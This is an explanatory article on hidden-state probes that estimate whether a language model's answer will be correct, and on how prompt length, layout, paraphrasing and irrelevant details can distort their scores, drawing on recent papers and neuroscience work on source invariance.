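# How input length, style and wording affect uncertainty detectors that read a language model's hidden states

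## How a probe estimates uncertainty from hidden states

An uncertainty detector estimates how likely a language model's answer to a question is to be right. Some detectors use only the model's output. They ask the same question repeatedly and check whether the answers agree, or ask the model how confident it is. Others use the model's hidden states, which are long lists of numbers it computes while processing a question. A small classifier called a probe can turn one of these lists into an estimate. The probe adds very little computation and can produce its estimate before the model starts answering, so a system still has time to decline the question, look up a source or pass the question to a larger model.

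Besides facts, hidden states encode the prompt's length, layout and wording, and a probe may come to depend on any of these. Its estimate can then change when someone rephrases the question or puts a paragraph of instructions in front of it, even though the model can answer just as well as before.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that "uncertainty" has no universally accepted formal definition, and that some authors use it interchangeably with "confidence". For a probe, high uncertainty means in practice that the answer will probably be wrong.

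### Tokens, layers and hidden states

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) gave six language models about 10,000 questions on cities, such as "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?" Software first splits a question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. The two models that Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* each have 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a ten-token question produces 320 hidden states, or about 1.3 million numbers.

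Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, write the computation compactly. The hidden state of token n at layer l is

h_n^(l) = f(h_1^(l−1), …, h_n^(l−1))

where f stands for the operations of the layer. The list on the right stops at n, so a hidden state can depend on its own token and on every earlier one, but never on a later one. At "Hungerford" the model has not yet processed "located". At the question mark it has processed everything, which is why so many probes read there. For the same reason, anything that comes before the question can leave a trace in that last vector. In the Hungerford experiment this included three worked examples, which the researchers added to fix the format of the answers.

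### The probe

A linear probe is a single formula:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state at the chosen read position (token and layer). The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, and w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results. The bias b is a single number that raises or lowers every score by the same amount. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any sum z to a value between 0 and 1. For example, 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12. The result p is the estimated probability that the answer is right. Some papers reverse the label, so that p is the probability of a hallucination (a fabricated or wrong answer), including *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) and *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026).

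The vector w is a direction in a space of several thousand dimensions, and the probe measures only how far h lies along it. A new prompt changes the score if it moves h along w, whatever the cause of the movement, but not if it moves h at right angles to w.

There is a simpler way to find a direction. Moreno Cencerrado's group average the hidden states of all the questions a model answered correctly, average those it got wrong, and take the difference between the two averages as w. The resulting score ranks questions but is not a probability. It needs little data: 2,560 questions did as well as the full 48,540. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) uses only fifty labelled examples and gets an AUROC of 0.693. (AUROC, explained below, is a ranking measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.)

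*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compares small neural networks with linear probes, which score a hidden state by its position along one straight line through thousands of dimensions. Across 12 pairings of model and dataset, the two never differ by more than 0.01 AUROC. The extra flexibility of a neural network makes almost no difference, at least on those datasets.

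### Training and testing

The model's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. The researcher gives the model the Hungerford question, saves the hidden state at the question's last token, and lets the model answer. Moreno Cencerrado's group set the temperature to zero, so the model chose its most probable token at every step and each question had one answer.

The next step is to mark the model's answers. If the model answers "United Kingdom", the question gets the correctness label 1; if it answers "Germany", the label is 0. The label depends on the model as well as the question, since another model may get the same question wrong. Automatic marking is also imprecise. Chen and colleagues accept a short factual answer when its word-overlap score against the reference exceeds 0.3, while Mrykhin and Malykh look for a matching string of text. String matching would reject "England" if the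 reference were "United Kingdom". In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled 30 answers per question instead of one. If 20 were right, the training set received 20 copies of the question labelled as known and 10 labelled as unknown.

An optimiser then fits w and b. The usual objective is binary cross-entropy, which for a label y charges the probe

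−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the answer was right and 2.30 if it was wrong, so training penalises confident mistakes heavily. The optimiser adjusts the weights until the average loss stops falling. The objective does not specify which information in h the probe should use. Fitting on 10,000 stored hidden states took Moreno Cencerrado's group under three minutes on an ordinary processor. The group also used about 160 hours of graphics-card time, mostly to collect hidden states from the models.

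The training set must contain wrong answers, which are getting harder to find with strong models. To deal with this, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) damage a copy of the model in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, randomly switching off parts of it or making it unlearn material. They train the probe on the damaged copy's hidden states and apply it to the original. This method improved calibration on hard questions with little loss on easy ones.

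Researchers test a probe on questions they did not use to fit it. Mrykhin and Malykh split TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, into 10,000 for training, 1,000 for choosing the layer and 17,944 for testing. If a dataset has several answers to each question, all the answers to a given question must be on the same side of the split. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) ensures this by scoring every answer with a probe that was not trained on that question.

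The directions that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found scored between 0.73 and 0.83 AUROC on held-out TriviaQA questions, depending on the model. Without retraining, they scored between 0.73 and 0.88 on the city questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they scored between 0.50 and 0.60, which is close to guessing.

### Reading before or after the answer

A detector that reads the last token of the prompt can use the whole input, including its topic, wording, length, layout, and any instructions and examples. The model has not generated an answer yet, so the answer's content and length cannot affect the score. If the model answered "United Kingdom" on one run and "Germany" on the next, both answers would get the same score. Chen and colleagues distinguish the uncertainty of a question x, written U(x), from the uncertainty of a particular answer y to it, written U(x, y).

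A detector that reads the end of the answer has access to all of this as well as the answer itself, including its phrasing, length and any hedging. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) compared the two read positions in *Semantic Entropy Probes* and found the earlier one only slightly worse.

Obeso's group scores every token of the answer as the model produces it. In a reply that places Hungerford in Germany, the score should jump at "Germany". The group uses the highest score within a name or date as the score for the whole name or date, because often only part of it is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the error may be only in the final digits.

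Wherever a probe reads the hidden states, it can use superficial cues such as length and question type. Long solutions go wrong more often than short ones, as *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* notes, so a detector that reads a finished solution can gain from length alone. A probe that reads before the answer is generated can't use the answer's length, but it can still use the prompt's. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicts from the last prompt token whether a model's code will pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881, though prompt length alone also beats guessing. A probe can also use the form of the question. Kossen and colleagues saw suspiciously high scores on BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, even from early layers. They traced these scores to the dataset's many yes-no questions, on which a model's answers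 have little room to vary, so a probe could score well just by recognising the question type.

### Ranking, calibration and thresholds

AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. It depends only on the order of the scores.

A detector is well calibrated when its scores match the proportion of answers that are right. If it gives 100 answers a score near 0.8, about 80 of them should be right. If only 65 are, the gap is 0.15. Kadavath and colleagues compute the expected calibration error by sorting predictions into ten bins with equal numbers of predictions and averaging the gaps.

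Anyone who uses a detector to block or flag answers must also choose a threshold, so they need a third measure, the share of errors the detector catches at a fixed rate of false alarms. The linear probe that Obeso and colleagues trained has an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers from the model Llama-3.3-70B, but it catches only 65% of fabricated names, dates and citations when the threshold is set to wrongly flag 10% of the correct ones.

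These measures can give different results. Suppose a detector scores eight answers, four right and four wrong, and flags those scoring below 0.5. Suppose also that adding a block of standing instructions before every question leaves the model's answers unchanged but raises w·h by 2 each time.

| | Original prompts | Padded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the right answers | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55 | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 |
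| Scores of the wrong answers | 0.60, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.92, 0.83, 0.76, 0.65 |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Average score | 0.56 | 0.87 |

Padding does not change the order of the scores, so the AUROC stays the same. In both columns, the right answer scores higher than the wrong one in 15 of the 16 possible pairs. But the detector now flags nothing, and its average confidence is 87% even though half the answers are wrong. Moving the threshold to 0.88 would fix the flagging in the padded column, but it would not help a system that receives both kinds of prompt, because padded wrong answers now score higher than many unpadded right ones. When all sixteen scores are pooled, the AUROC is 0.81. An evaluation that tests each prompt format separately would not show this drop.

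Real detectors can also rank statements fairly well but give poor probabilities. Azaria and Mitchell tested their classifier on 245 statements written by one of their models. Using the last layer, it had an AUROC of 0.76 but labelled only 62% of the statements correctly with a threshold of 0.5. When they used part of the data to choose a threshold, which was about 0.87, accuracy on the rest was 71%. Kadavath and colleagues trained a detector only on trivia, and it had a higher AUROC on arithmetic (0.93) than on trivia (0.86). But the mean squared error of its probabilities on arithmetic was 0.194, compared with 0.042 for a detector whose training included arithmetic.

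The method that ranks best is not necessarily the best calibrated. Chen and colleagues tested training-free scores based on the probability a model gives to "yes" when asked whether it can answer. On TriviaQA with a 14-billion-parameter model, their weighted average across layers and tokens ranked best, with an AUROC of 0.72 and a calibration error of 0.27. A plain average ranked worse, with an AUROC of 0.67, but its calibration error was 0.04. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports AUROC alongside a measure taken at a fixed threshold of 0.5, and that measure changes whenever the distribution of scores does.

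### From early probes to current ones

Kadavath and colleagues' detector, called P(IK) for "I know", was not strictly a probe, because they retrained the whole language model along with the added classifier. They also raised a doubt that remains unresolved in the field, which is that such a detector might measure how hard a question is for models in general. To check, they compared two models with different training data on the questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average score was 0.46 on the questions only it got right and 0.41 on those only model B got right. The difference suggests that the score reflects something specific to the model, but the difference is small.

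Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on a language model's hidden states, without changing the model itself, to separate true statements from false ones. They did this for two language models and always tested on a topic absent from training. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for one model and 83% for the other. They chose hidden states partly because the probability a model assigns to a sentence depends heavily on the sentence's length and on how common its words are. Their own examples suggest that wording can also affect a classifier that reads hidden states. The classifier gave "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" a score of 0.99, but the score fell to 0.71 when the name was misspelt and to 0.05 when "basketeer", a rare word for the same thing, replaced "basketball player".

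Kossen and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict whether semantic entropy was high or low, instead of whether an answer was correct. To measure semantic entropy, they sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and calculated how widely the answers were spread across the groups. Training the probe this way doesn't require reference answers. It did about as well as a probe trained on correctness labels on familiar datasets and better on unfamiliar ones, by about 8 AUROC points for Llama-2-7B and 10 for Mistral-7B in tests with short answers. One explanation they offer is that correctness probes rely on features specific to their training data.

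Current probes locate errors more precisely than earlier ones and are somewhat more accurate. Probes from Obeso's group can flag a fabricated name in the middle of a long reply, though on long replies, those trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 AUROC lower than those trained on long replies. Mrykhin and Malykh insert a few trainable vectors into the input, which raised AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.76 to 0.86 for one 8-billion-parameter model. Probes still transfer poorly to new data. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained on two datasets and tested on a third, the ordinary linear probe scored between 0.51 and 0.57, and the version with added vectors scored between 0.52 and 0.63.

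## What makes a feature irrelevant to the question

A query-irrelevant feature is a property of the input, such as length or style, that can change without changing the meaning of the question or whether the model has the knowledge to answer it. The name is only a description; neuroscientists use the term "nuisance variables," and researchers who study language models often use "irrelevant details."

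The definition has three conditions, and a feature can meet some of them without meeting the others. A researcher who checks one and assumes the others hold may reject a working detector or accept a faulty one.

### Three conditions

Suppose a researcher edits a question.

1. The edit is meaning-preserving if the right answer stays the same.
2. The edit is behaviour-preserving if the model's own answer stays the same, right or wrong.
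3. The edited feature is uninformative if, among questions the model knows equally well, it does not help to predict whether the model will be right.

Write C for whether the answer is right, K for how well the model knows it, and F for the feature. The third condition is then

P(C | K, F) = P(C | K)

A single pair of prompts is enough to check the first two conditions. The third concerns a whole collection of questions.

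A paraphrase can change a model's answer without changing the correct answer. If "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?" is reworded as "Hungerford is a city in which country?", the correct answer is still "United Kingdom", but a model could switch to "Germany".

The reverse also happens. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, point out that language models link Barack Obama with Chicago. A model may therefore complete both "Barack Obama studied in the city of" and "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The second answer is wrong, because Obama was born in Honolulu.

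Length can meet the first two conditions and fail the third. Adding a polite sentence before an arithmetic problem usually changes neither the right answer nor the model's answer. But longer problems tend to have more steps, and a model is more likely to make a mistake in ten steps than in two, even if it can do each kind of step. Length therefore helps predict errors across a set of such problems.

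Finally, replacing Paris with Rome in "In which country is Paris?" changes the right answer and presumably the model's answer too. If the model knows both cities equally well, the choice of city doesn't help predict whether the model will answer correctly, so only the third condition holds.

### Marking the answers again

If an edit preserves both the right answer and the model's answer, correctness can't change. If it preserves only one of them, correctness may change. The detector's score should change when correctness does and stay the same otherwise. For example, it should fall when a paraphrase makes the model answer wrongly. A researcher therefore has to run the model on every edited prompt and mark the new answer.

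Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, tested whether rewording a factual question can make a model answer it wrongly. They trained a small language model to paraphrase questions, rewarding it for paraphrases that differed from one another and for paraphrases that led a question-answering model into error. A paraphrase earned no reward if another model, DeepSeek-V3, judged that it changed the question's meaning. They then tried the paraphrases on eight models, using only questions that each model had answered correctly in the original wording. They turned off random sampling, so any change in an answer came from the new wording.

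On SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B lost 37% of its right answers when each question was paraphrased once, and GPT-5 lost 10%. With five paraphrases per question, at least one caused an error on 74% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 26% for GPT-5. Ordinary rewording should cause fewer errors, since this paraphraser learned to cause them and its instructions suggest devices such as double negatives and nested clauses.

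Suppose a researcher tests a detector on these paraphrases but keeps the old correctness labels. Qwen2.5-7B originally gave 2,288 right answers, but it got 842 of those wrong after paraphrasing. A perfect detector would lower its score on only those 842, and the researcher would count each one as a false alarm because the old labels still mark it correct.

The surface features of a paraphrase are a poor guide to whether it changed the model's answer. With Qwen2.5-3B as the answering model, paraphrases that caused errors were on average only slightly longer and more complex than harmless ones, and the two groups overlapped heavily. The hidden states may be a better guide. Yu and colleagues traced three examples layer by layer and found that, in the later layers, the original question moved the model towards the right answer while the paraphrase moved it towards a wrong one. They did not test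 whether a probe could detect this change.

Paraphrases must also be checked to see whether they keep the original meaning. Graduate students compared paraphrases of 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, with the originals and judged 83% of single paraphrases faithful. DeepSeek-V3 judged 87% faithful on the full set. The four-point gap matters little for Qwen2.5-7B, which lost 46% of its right answers on TruthfulQA. GPT-5 lost only 6%, and some of that loss may come from paraphrases that asked a slightly different question.

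One right-or-wrong mark per prompt is also a coarse measure. Suppose an edit lowers the model's chance of answering correctly from 95% to 60%. With sampling turned off, the model may well give the right answer both times, so a detector whose score correctly fell from 0.95 to 0.60 would appear to have failed. Sampling many answers to each version avoids this problem. Kadavath and colleagues, for example, labelled each question from 30 answers. Researchers can also check whether accuracy falls by about 20 points across a group of questions where the score falls by 0.2 on average.

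Even whether a model knows the answer is a matter of degree. Yu and colleagues generated eight paraphrases of each SimpleQuestions item, kept the faithful ones and gave them to Qwen3-8B. The model answered 38% of the items correctly in at least one wording but only 6% in every wording. Lucky guesses probably explain some of the difference. Still, for about a third of the questions, a plain yes or no can't describe whether the model knows the answer, and K is better treated as the share of wordings it answers correctly.

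### Length that tracks difficulty

Longer questions are often harder, so a probe that gives them lower scores is partly right. In the invented set of 1,000 questions below, the model correctly answers fewer of the long ones.

| | Short questions | Long questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 500 | 500 |
| Answers the model knows | 400 | 200 |
| Accuracy when it knows | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy when it does not | 5% | 5% |
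| Overall accuracy | 77% | 41% |

Length predicts correctness well in this set, but it meets the third condition exactly, because accuracy on the questions the model knows is 95% at every length. A detector that could read the model's knowledge perfectly would therefore gain nothing from length. Real probes read that knowledge imperfectly, so length improves their predictions, and training can build it into their weights.

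Suppose someone pads a short question until it is as long as the long ones. Padding doesn't change the model's knowledge, so accuracy on such questions should stay at 77%, but the score from a probe that relies on length will drop towards 0.41. Whether length counts as query-irrelevant therefore depends on how it changes. It is irrelevant when it comes from padding, even though it is informative across the questions people naturally ask.

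Question difficulty can account for much of a probe's apparent success. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a probe with several predictors that use only the prompt, including one that also receives the question's category. The categories differ greatly in difficulty, with model accuracies of 62%, 33% and 20%. The probe predicted correctness better than the best of these predictors by about three percentage points at most, which is within the variation between test splits. On obscure questions, it did 2.5 points worse.

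*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* similarly reports that hidden states from early in a model's reasoning add little for comparing answers to different questions once the baseline includes difficulty. They still help to tell a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. Question length and difficulty are identical in that comparison, so the hidden states must carry other information. A detector that reads only the prompt can't use this information, because it gives every answer to the same question the same score.

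The length of an answer is relevant because a longer answer has more places for an error. On one dataset in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, one model's hallucination rate rises from 0.27 in the shortest fifth of its answers to 0.85 in the longest fifth. However, the uncertainty estimators in that study show no consistent dependence on answer length.

### Familiarity with the subject

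A model may have learned a lot about Barack Obama and almost nothing about a private citizen named Brenda Johnston. Cheang and colleagues argue that hidden states mainly reflect how much the model has learned about a person, and that probes meant to detect truth detect this instead.

They gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 incomplete statements to finish, built from Wikidata. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked the attention that carries information from the subject's name to later tokens, and measured how much the model's predictions shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for right answers, they called the error an associated hallucination. A typical example is placing Obama's birth in Chicago, which draws on something the model learned about him. The remaining errors are unassociated, such as an arbitrary birthplace for Brenda Johnston. Llama made 1,406 associated errors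 and 7,381 unassociated ones.

The AUROC for telling each kind of error from right answers was as follows for Llama.

| Detector | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Subject's monthly Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views predict unassociated errors almost as well as the probe does, even though they involve no language model. A probe could therefore score nearly 0.93 by detecting only how well known the subject is.

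The associated errors are more revealing because Cheang and colleagues selected them for relying on the subject at least as strongly as right answers do on average. Comparing them with right answers therefore comes close to holding familiarity fixed. As expected, page views then predict correctness no better than chance. The probe still has an AUROC of 0.69 (0.63 for Mistral), which suggests that the hidden states hold some information about correctness beyond familiarity, though the signal is too weak to rely on.

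Familiarity is not a query-irrelevant feature, because changing it requires asking about someone else. It is also a useful predictor of correctness: Llama got 5% of answers right in the least-viewed of three groups of subjects and 52% in the most-viewed. But it doesn't help when correctness changes and familiarity does not. If a model answers "Chicago" both when asked where Obama studied and when asked where he was born, a detector should score the second answer lower, but one that measures familiarity would score both about the same.

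Paraphrase tests could easily miss this problem because rewording a question keeps its subject. A detector that measured only familiarity with the subject would therefore give similar scores across paraphrases. Stability under rewording is desirable, but it is weak evidence that a detector measures knowledge. A better test would also include edits that keep the subject and change what is asked about it.

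### Details the model fails to ignore

In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) ask Qwen2.5-7B for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s in a laboratory with a floor area of 10 m². The model correctly answers 36 J, and it gives the same answer when the floor area is 20, 40 or 80 m². But the probability it assigns to that answer is almost two-thirds lower at 80 m² than at 10 m².

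The researchers built 155 families of four prompts like these. Each family varies one detail, and they used algebra software to prove that the detail cannot affect the right answer, so the first condition does not depend on anyone's judgement. They count a model as sensitive on a family if the probability of the right answer falls by about 40% or more from the first prompt to any of the others. Of the 140 families tested, Qwen2.5-7B was sensitive on 70 and Llama-3.1-8B on 32, but only 25 families affected both. Some of the largest drops came when the irrelevant number was close to the answer. In one problem with an answer of 6.928 N·m, an unconnected torque of 6.9 N·m cut the probability by a factor of more than 20,000.

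Whether a detector is right to give a lower score because of the floor area depends on how the system chooses its answers. If the system always takes the model's most probable answer, it still gets 36 J, so a lower score is a false alarm. If it samples its answers, it will get 36 J less often, so a lower score may be accurate. This is uncertain because the measurement covers only one exact string, and some of the lost probability could have gone to other ways of writing the right answer.

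Hidden states partly predict this sensitivity. A linear probe at the last token of the prompt predicted which families Qwen was sensitive on with an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.651 for a classifier that used the prompt's words. A probe trained to predict correctness predicted sensitivity just as well, at 0.766, since the sensitive problems tend to be the hard ones. But difficulty probably doesn't fully explain the sensitivity probe's performance, because its AUROC fell only to 0.738 when Mishra and colleagues removed the part of its score that correctness could explain.

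Reading hidden states may not be worth the extra effort here. A classifier based on how widely the model spreads its next-token probabilities reached 0.727, and 135 families are too few to distinguish that from the probe's 0.760. It is also unclear whether the probe works on new kinds of problem. When the researchers held out whole areas of physics, its result was statistically indistinguishable from one with shuffled labels.

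The floor area is irrelevant to the physics, but its effect on the model can still matter to a detector. If irrelevant numbers in a problem make the model more likely to answer wrongly, the detector's score should reflect that. A detector should ignore a surface feature only to the extent that the feature doesn't affect the model's accuracy.

### Source invariance

Neuroscientists face much the same problem when they look for uncertainty in the brain. When someone judges the speed of a car at night, some neurons become more active as it gets darker, and the observer also becomes less certain. The neurons could represent uncertainty about the speed, or they could just represent darkness. In *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024) propose testing this by comparing a level of rain and a level of darkness that make the observer equally uncertain. If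 the neurons respond in the same way to both, they represent uncertainty. Under this criterion, called source invariance, a signal represents uncertainty only to the extent that it does not reveal the cause.

An uncertainty detector should respond to a change in an input's appearance if the change makes the task harder. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (Walker, Pohl and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of judging the angle of a striped pattern. Low contrast makes the angle harder to judge, so a signal for uncertainty ought to respond to contrast. It should also vary when contrast is fixed and something else makes the task harder. In the model of vision in *A probabilistic population code based on neural samples* (2018), changing an image's contrast changes the uncertainty about what it shows, but changing its brightness does not. Likewise, a detector for a language model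 should respond to typos that cause errors and ignore a formatting change that doesn't affect accuracy.

Some brain signals come close to meeting the criterion. Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and colleagues (2020), in *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability*, made images uncertain in several ways and recorded from the visual cortex of macaques. The variability of the neurons' responses followed the uncertainty, largely regardless of its source. *Uncertainty leads to persistent effects on reach representations in dorsal premotor cortex* describes a control that would suit language models well. The researchers showed a monkey cues that looked almost exactly like the uncertain ones, but with an extra coloured line that revealed the answer. The extra activity they had linked to uncertainty was much weaker with these cues. The equivalent for a probe would be a question that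 looks long and technical but that the model always answers correctly.

Source invariance, taken literally, is too strict for language models. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) measures invariance as the mutual information I(z; n) between a representation z and a nuisance n, which is zero when z contains no information about n. That is a reasonable goal for the paper's example of handwritten digits partly covered by clutter, because the clutter is unrelated to the digit underneath. A question's length, however, is related to its difficulty. In the invented set of 1,000 questions, a calibrated score must average 0.77 on short questions and 0.41 on long ones, so anyone who sees an accurate detector's score can make a fair guess at the question's length.

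A workable version compares only questions on which the model is equally reliable. Write s for the detector's score and q for the model's actual chance of being right. The requirement becomes

I(s; n | q) = 0

Two questions that the model answers correctly 60% of the time should get similar scores, even if one is hard because its subject is obscure and the other because its wording is garbled.

Current detectors probably don't meet even this standard. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests uncertainty methods on a dataset that separates uncertainty from gaps in knowledge, ambiguous questions and questions with varied possible answers. Different families of methods fail on different sources of uncertainty, and none handles them all. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) finds several directions in the hidden states that each predict correctness, often nearly at right angles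 and suited to different tasks. Mishra and colleagues saw the same with two kinds of irrelevant detail. The cosine between the two probes' directions was 0.018, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle.

That last number is weaker evidence than it looks. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions, the size of Qwen's hidden states, typically have a cosine of about 0.017, positive or negative. Probes fitted to about a hundred examples are very noisy, so they could be nearly perpendicular even if the model had a shared signal. The cross-decoding test that Lippl and colleagues suggest would be more informative. For a language model, this would mean training a probe on errors from one source, such as obscure subjects, and testing it on errors from another, such as ambiguous wording.

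There is also no reason to want the hidden states to leave out the cause of the uncertainty, since the remedy depends on it. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) matches each source of uncertainty with a remedy: a clarifying question for an ambiguous prompt, a document search for missing knowledge, and different sampling settings for randomness in generation. A system can't choose among these from a single score. *U-Space* (2026) separates directions for ambiguity, missing information and conflicting evidence within the hidden states, and also produces one overall score. Lippl and colleagues treat source invariance as a matter of degree and accept that the same neurons may represent both uncertainty and its cause.

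## Why hidden states record length, formatting and style

A language model learns by predicting the next token of existing text, and that token depends on the text's layout and tone as well as its meaning. The training loss for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Training therefore favours tracking any feature of the text that improves prediction, even if it has nothing to do with facts.

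Formatting helps a language model predict what comes next. For example, after two answer options labelled A and B, the next line probably starts with C. Phrasing helps too, because "Hey, any idea where Hungerford is?" usually gets a casual reply, while "State the country in which Hungerford is located" gets a formal one. The model predicts the first word of its reply from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, so information about style and layout is useful there. Many uncertainty detectors read the same hidden state.

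Tracking length helps a model predict text in documents with lines wrapped at a fixed width, such as old emails and court rulings. To predict a line break, the model has to count the characters since the last one, compare the count with the usual width, and check whether the next word fits. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025). They rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

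After the first layers, a linear probe could read the running character count with an R² of 0.985, where R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for and 1 is perfect. When the researchers deleted the part of the hidden state that holds the count, the model became much worse at predicting line breaks but not other tokens. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* finds that, as a small model learns the same task, the count takes shape in its hidden states at about the same time as it starts to predict line breaks accurately. This timing is consistent with the task causing the model to keep the count.

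### How a single vector can reveal the prompt's length

Many models receive positional encodings, which are numbers that mark each token's place in the text. But a model can compute positions without them if it uses causal attention. In attention, a layer mixes information from other tokens into the current one as a weighted average. Causal attention excludes later tokens from that average. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that with neither this restriction nor positional encodings, shuffling the other tokens wouldn't change the result at a given token. The restriction makes each token average over a different number of tokens.

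*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that one layer is enough to recover a token's position. Suppose the text starts with a special marker, and one coordinate is 1 for the marker and 0 for every other token. If attention spreads evenly over t tokens, that coordinate averages 1/t, which is 0.1 at the tenth token and 0.01 at the hundredth. The next part of the layer can convert 1/t back into t.

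The proof shows only that a model could do this. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters without positional encodings, and probes could still predict absolute positions from the models' hidden states. The information appeared over the first few layers. The paper conjectures that the models count the preceding tokens, much as in the construction above.

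The position of a prompt's last token equals the prompt's length, so a detector that reads only the hidden state at that token may still have access to that length.

### Why early information persists

Each layer adds its results to the vector it receives instead of replacing it:

h^(l) = h^(l−1) + a^(l) + m^(l)

Here a^(l) is the output of the layer's attention, and m^(l) is the output of its feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. After L layers, the hidden state is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added. A count that the first layer wrote stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. The 2023 proof has to assume that this cancelling doesn't happen when it describes how later layers could use the position.

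In practice, much of the information survives. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) had models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families summarise sentences, then trained small neural networks to predict how many tokens a model had generated so far. Networks using the second layer's attention output achieved an R² between 0.94 and 0.99 for nearly every combination of model and prompt. With the final output of Llama-2-7B's last layer, R² was still 0.85 for the plainest prompt.

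A probe can fail even when the information is present. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, with the same prompt, R² was 0.94 for the attention output but 0.00 once the layer had added that output to the token's starting vector. The sum must still have contained the count, because it is the feed-forward network's only input, and R² from that network's output was 0.84. Presumably the large differences between word vectors masked the count in the sum.

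### Why one feature can move the readout of another

Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, but Gurnee and colleagues describe those of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a dictionary of 10 million features. Each feature is a direction, and with more directions than dimensions, they cannot all be at right angles, so some overlap. For example, the model represents 150 possible character counts mostly in six dimensions. When the researchers trained a separate probe for each count, each probe responded strongly to its own count and its neighbours, hardly at all to counts a little further away, and weakly to more distant ones.

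The model can tolerate such overlaps because its attention step suppresses weak matches. A linear probe has no such step, and adds up every contribution. If a change in the prompt moves the hidden state by Δh, the probe's sum changes by

w·Δh = |w| |Δh| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the probe's direction and the movement. Suppose w has length 1 and a block of instructions moves the hidden state by 40 units in a direction that is almost at right angles to w, with a cosine of 0.05. The sum still rises by 2, which is enough to take a score from 0.5 to 0.88. A probe's score can therefore respond to length or layout even if its direction mostly represents knowledge.

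### What probes have decoded

Researchers decoded length from text representations well before current language models existed. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) used several kinds of neural network to turn sentences of 5 to 28 words into one vector each. They then trained a classifier to sort the vectors into six length bands. Always choosing the most common band would have been right 20% of the time.

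Sentence length could be predicted with about 99% accuracy from networks trained to reproduce their input sentence, and with 78 to 90% accuracy from networks trained to translate it. For the translation networks, accuracy fell during training even as the translations improved. These results fit the training-task explanation, because length matters more for reproducing a sentence exactly than for translating it. Training isn't the only cause, though, since one design with positional encodings allowed 90% accuracy with random, untrained weights. Averaging the vectors of a sentence's words allowed 67%, perhaps because vectors pointing in different directions partly cancel out, so longer sentences have shorter average vectors. A detector may therefore still be able to infer length from pooled hidden states.

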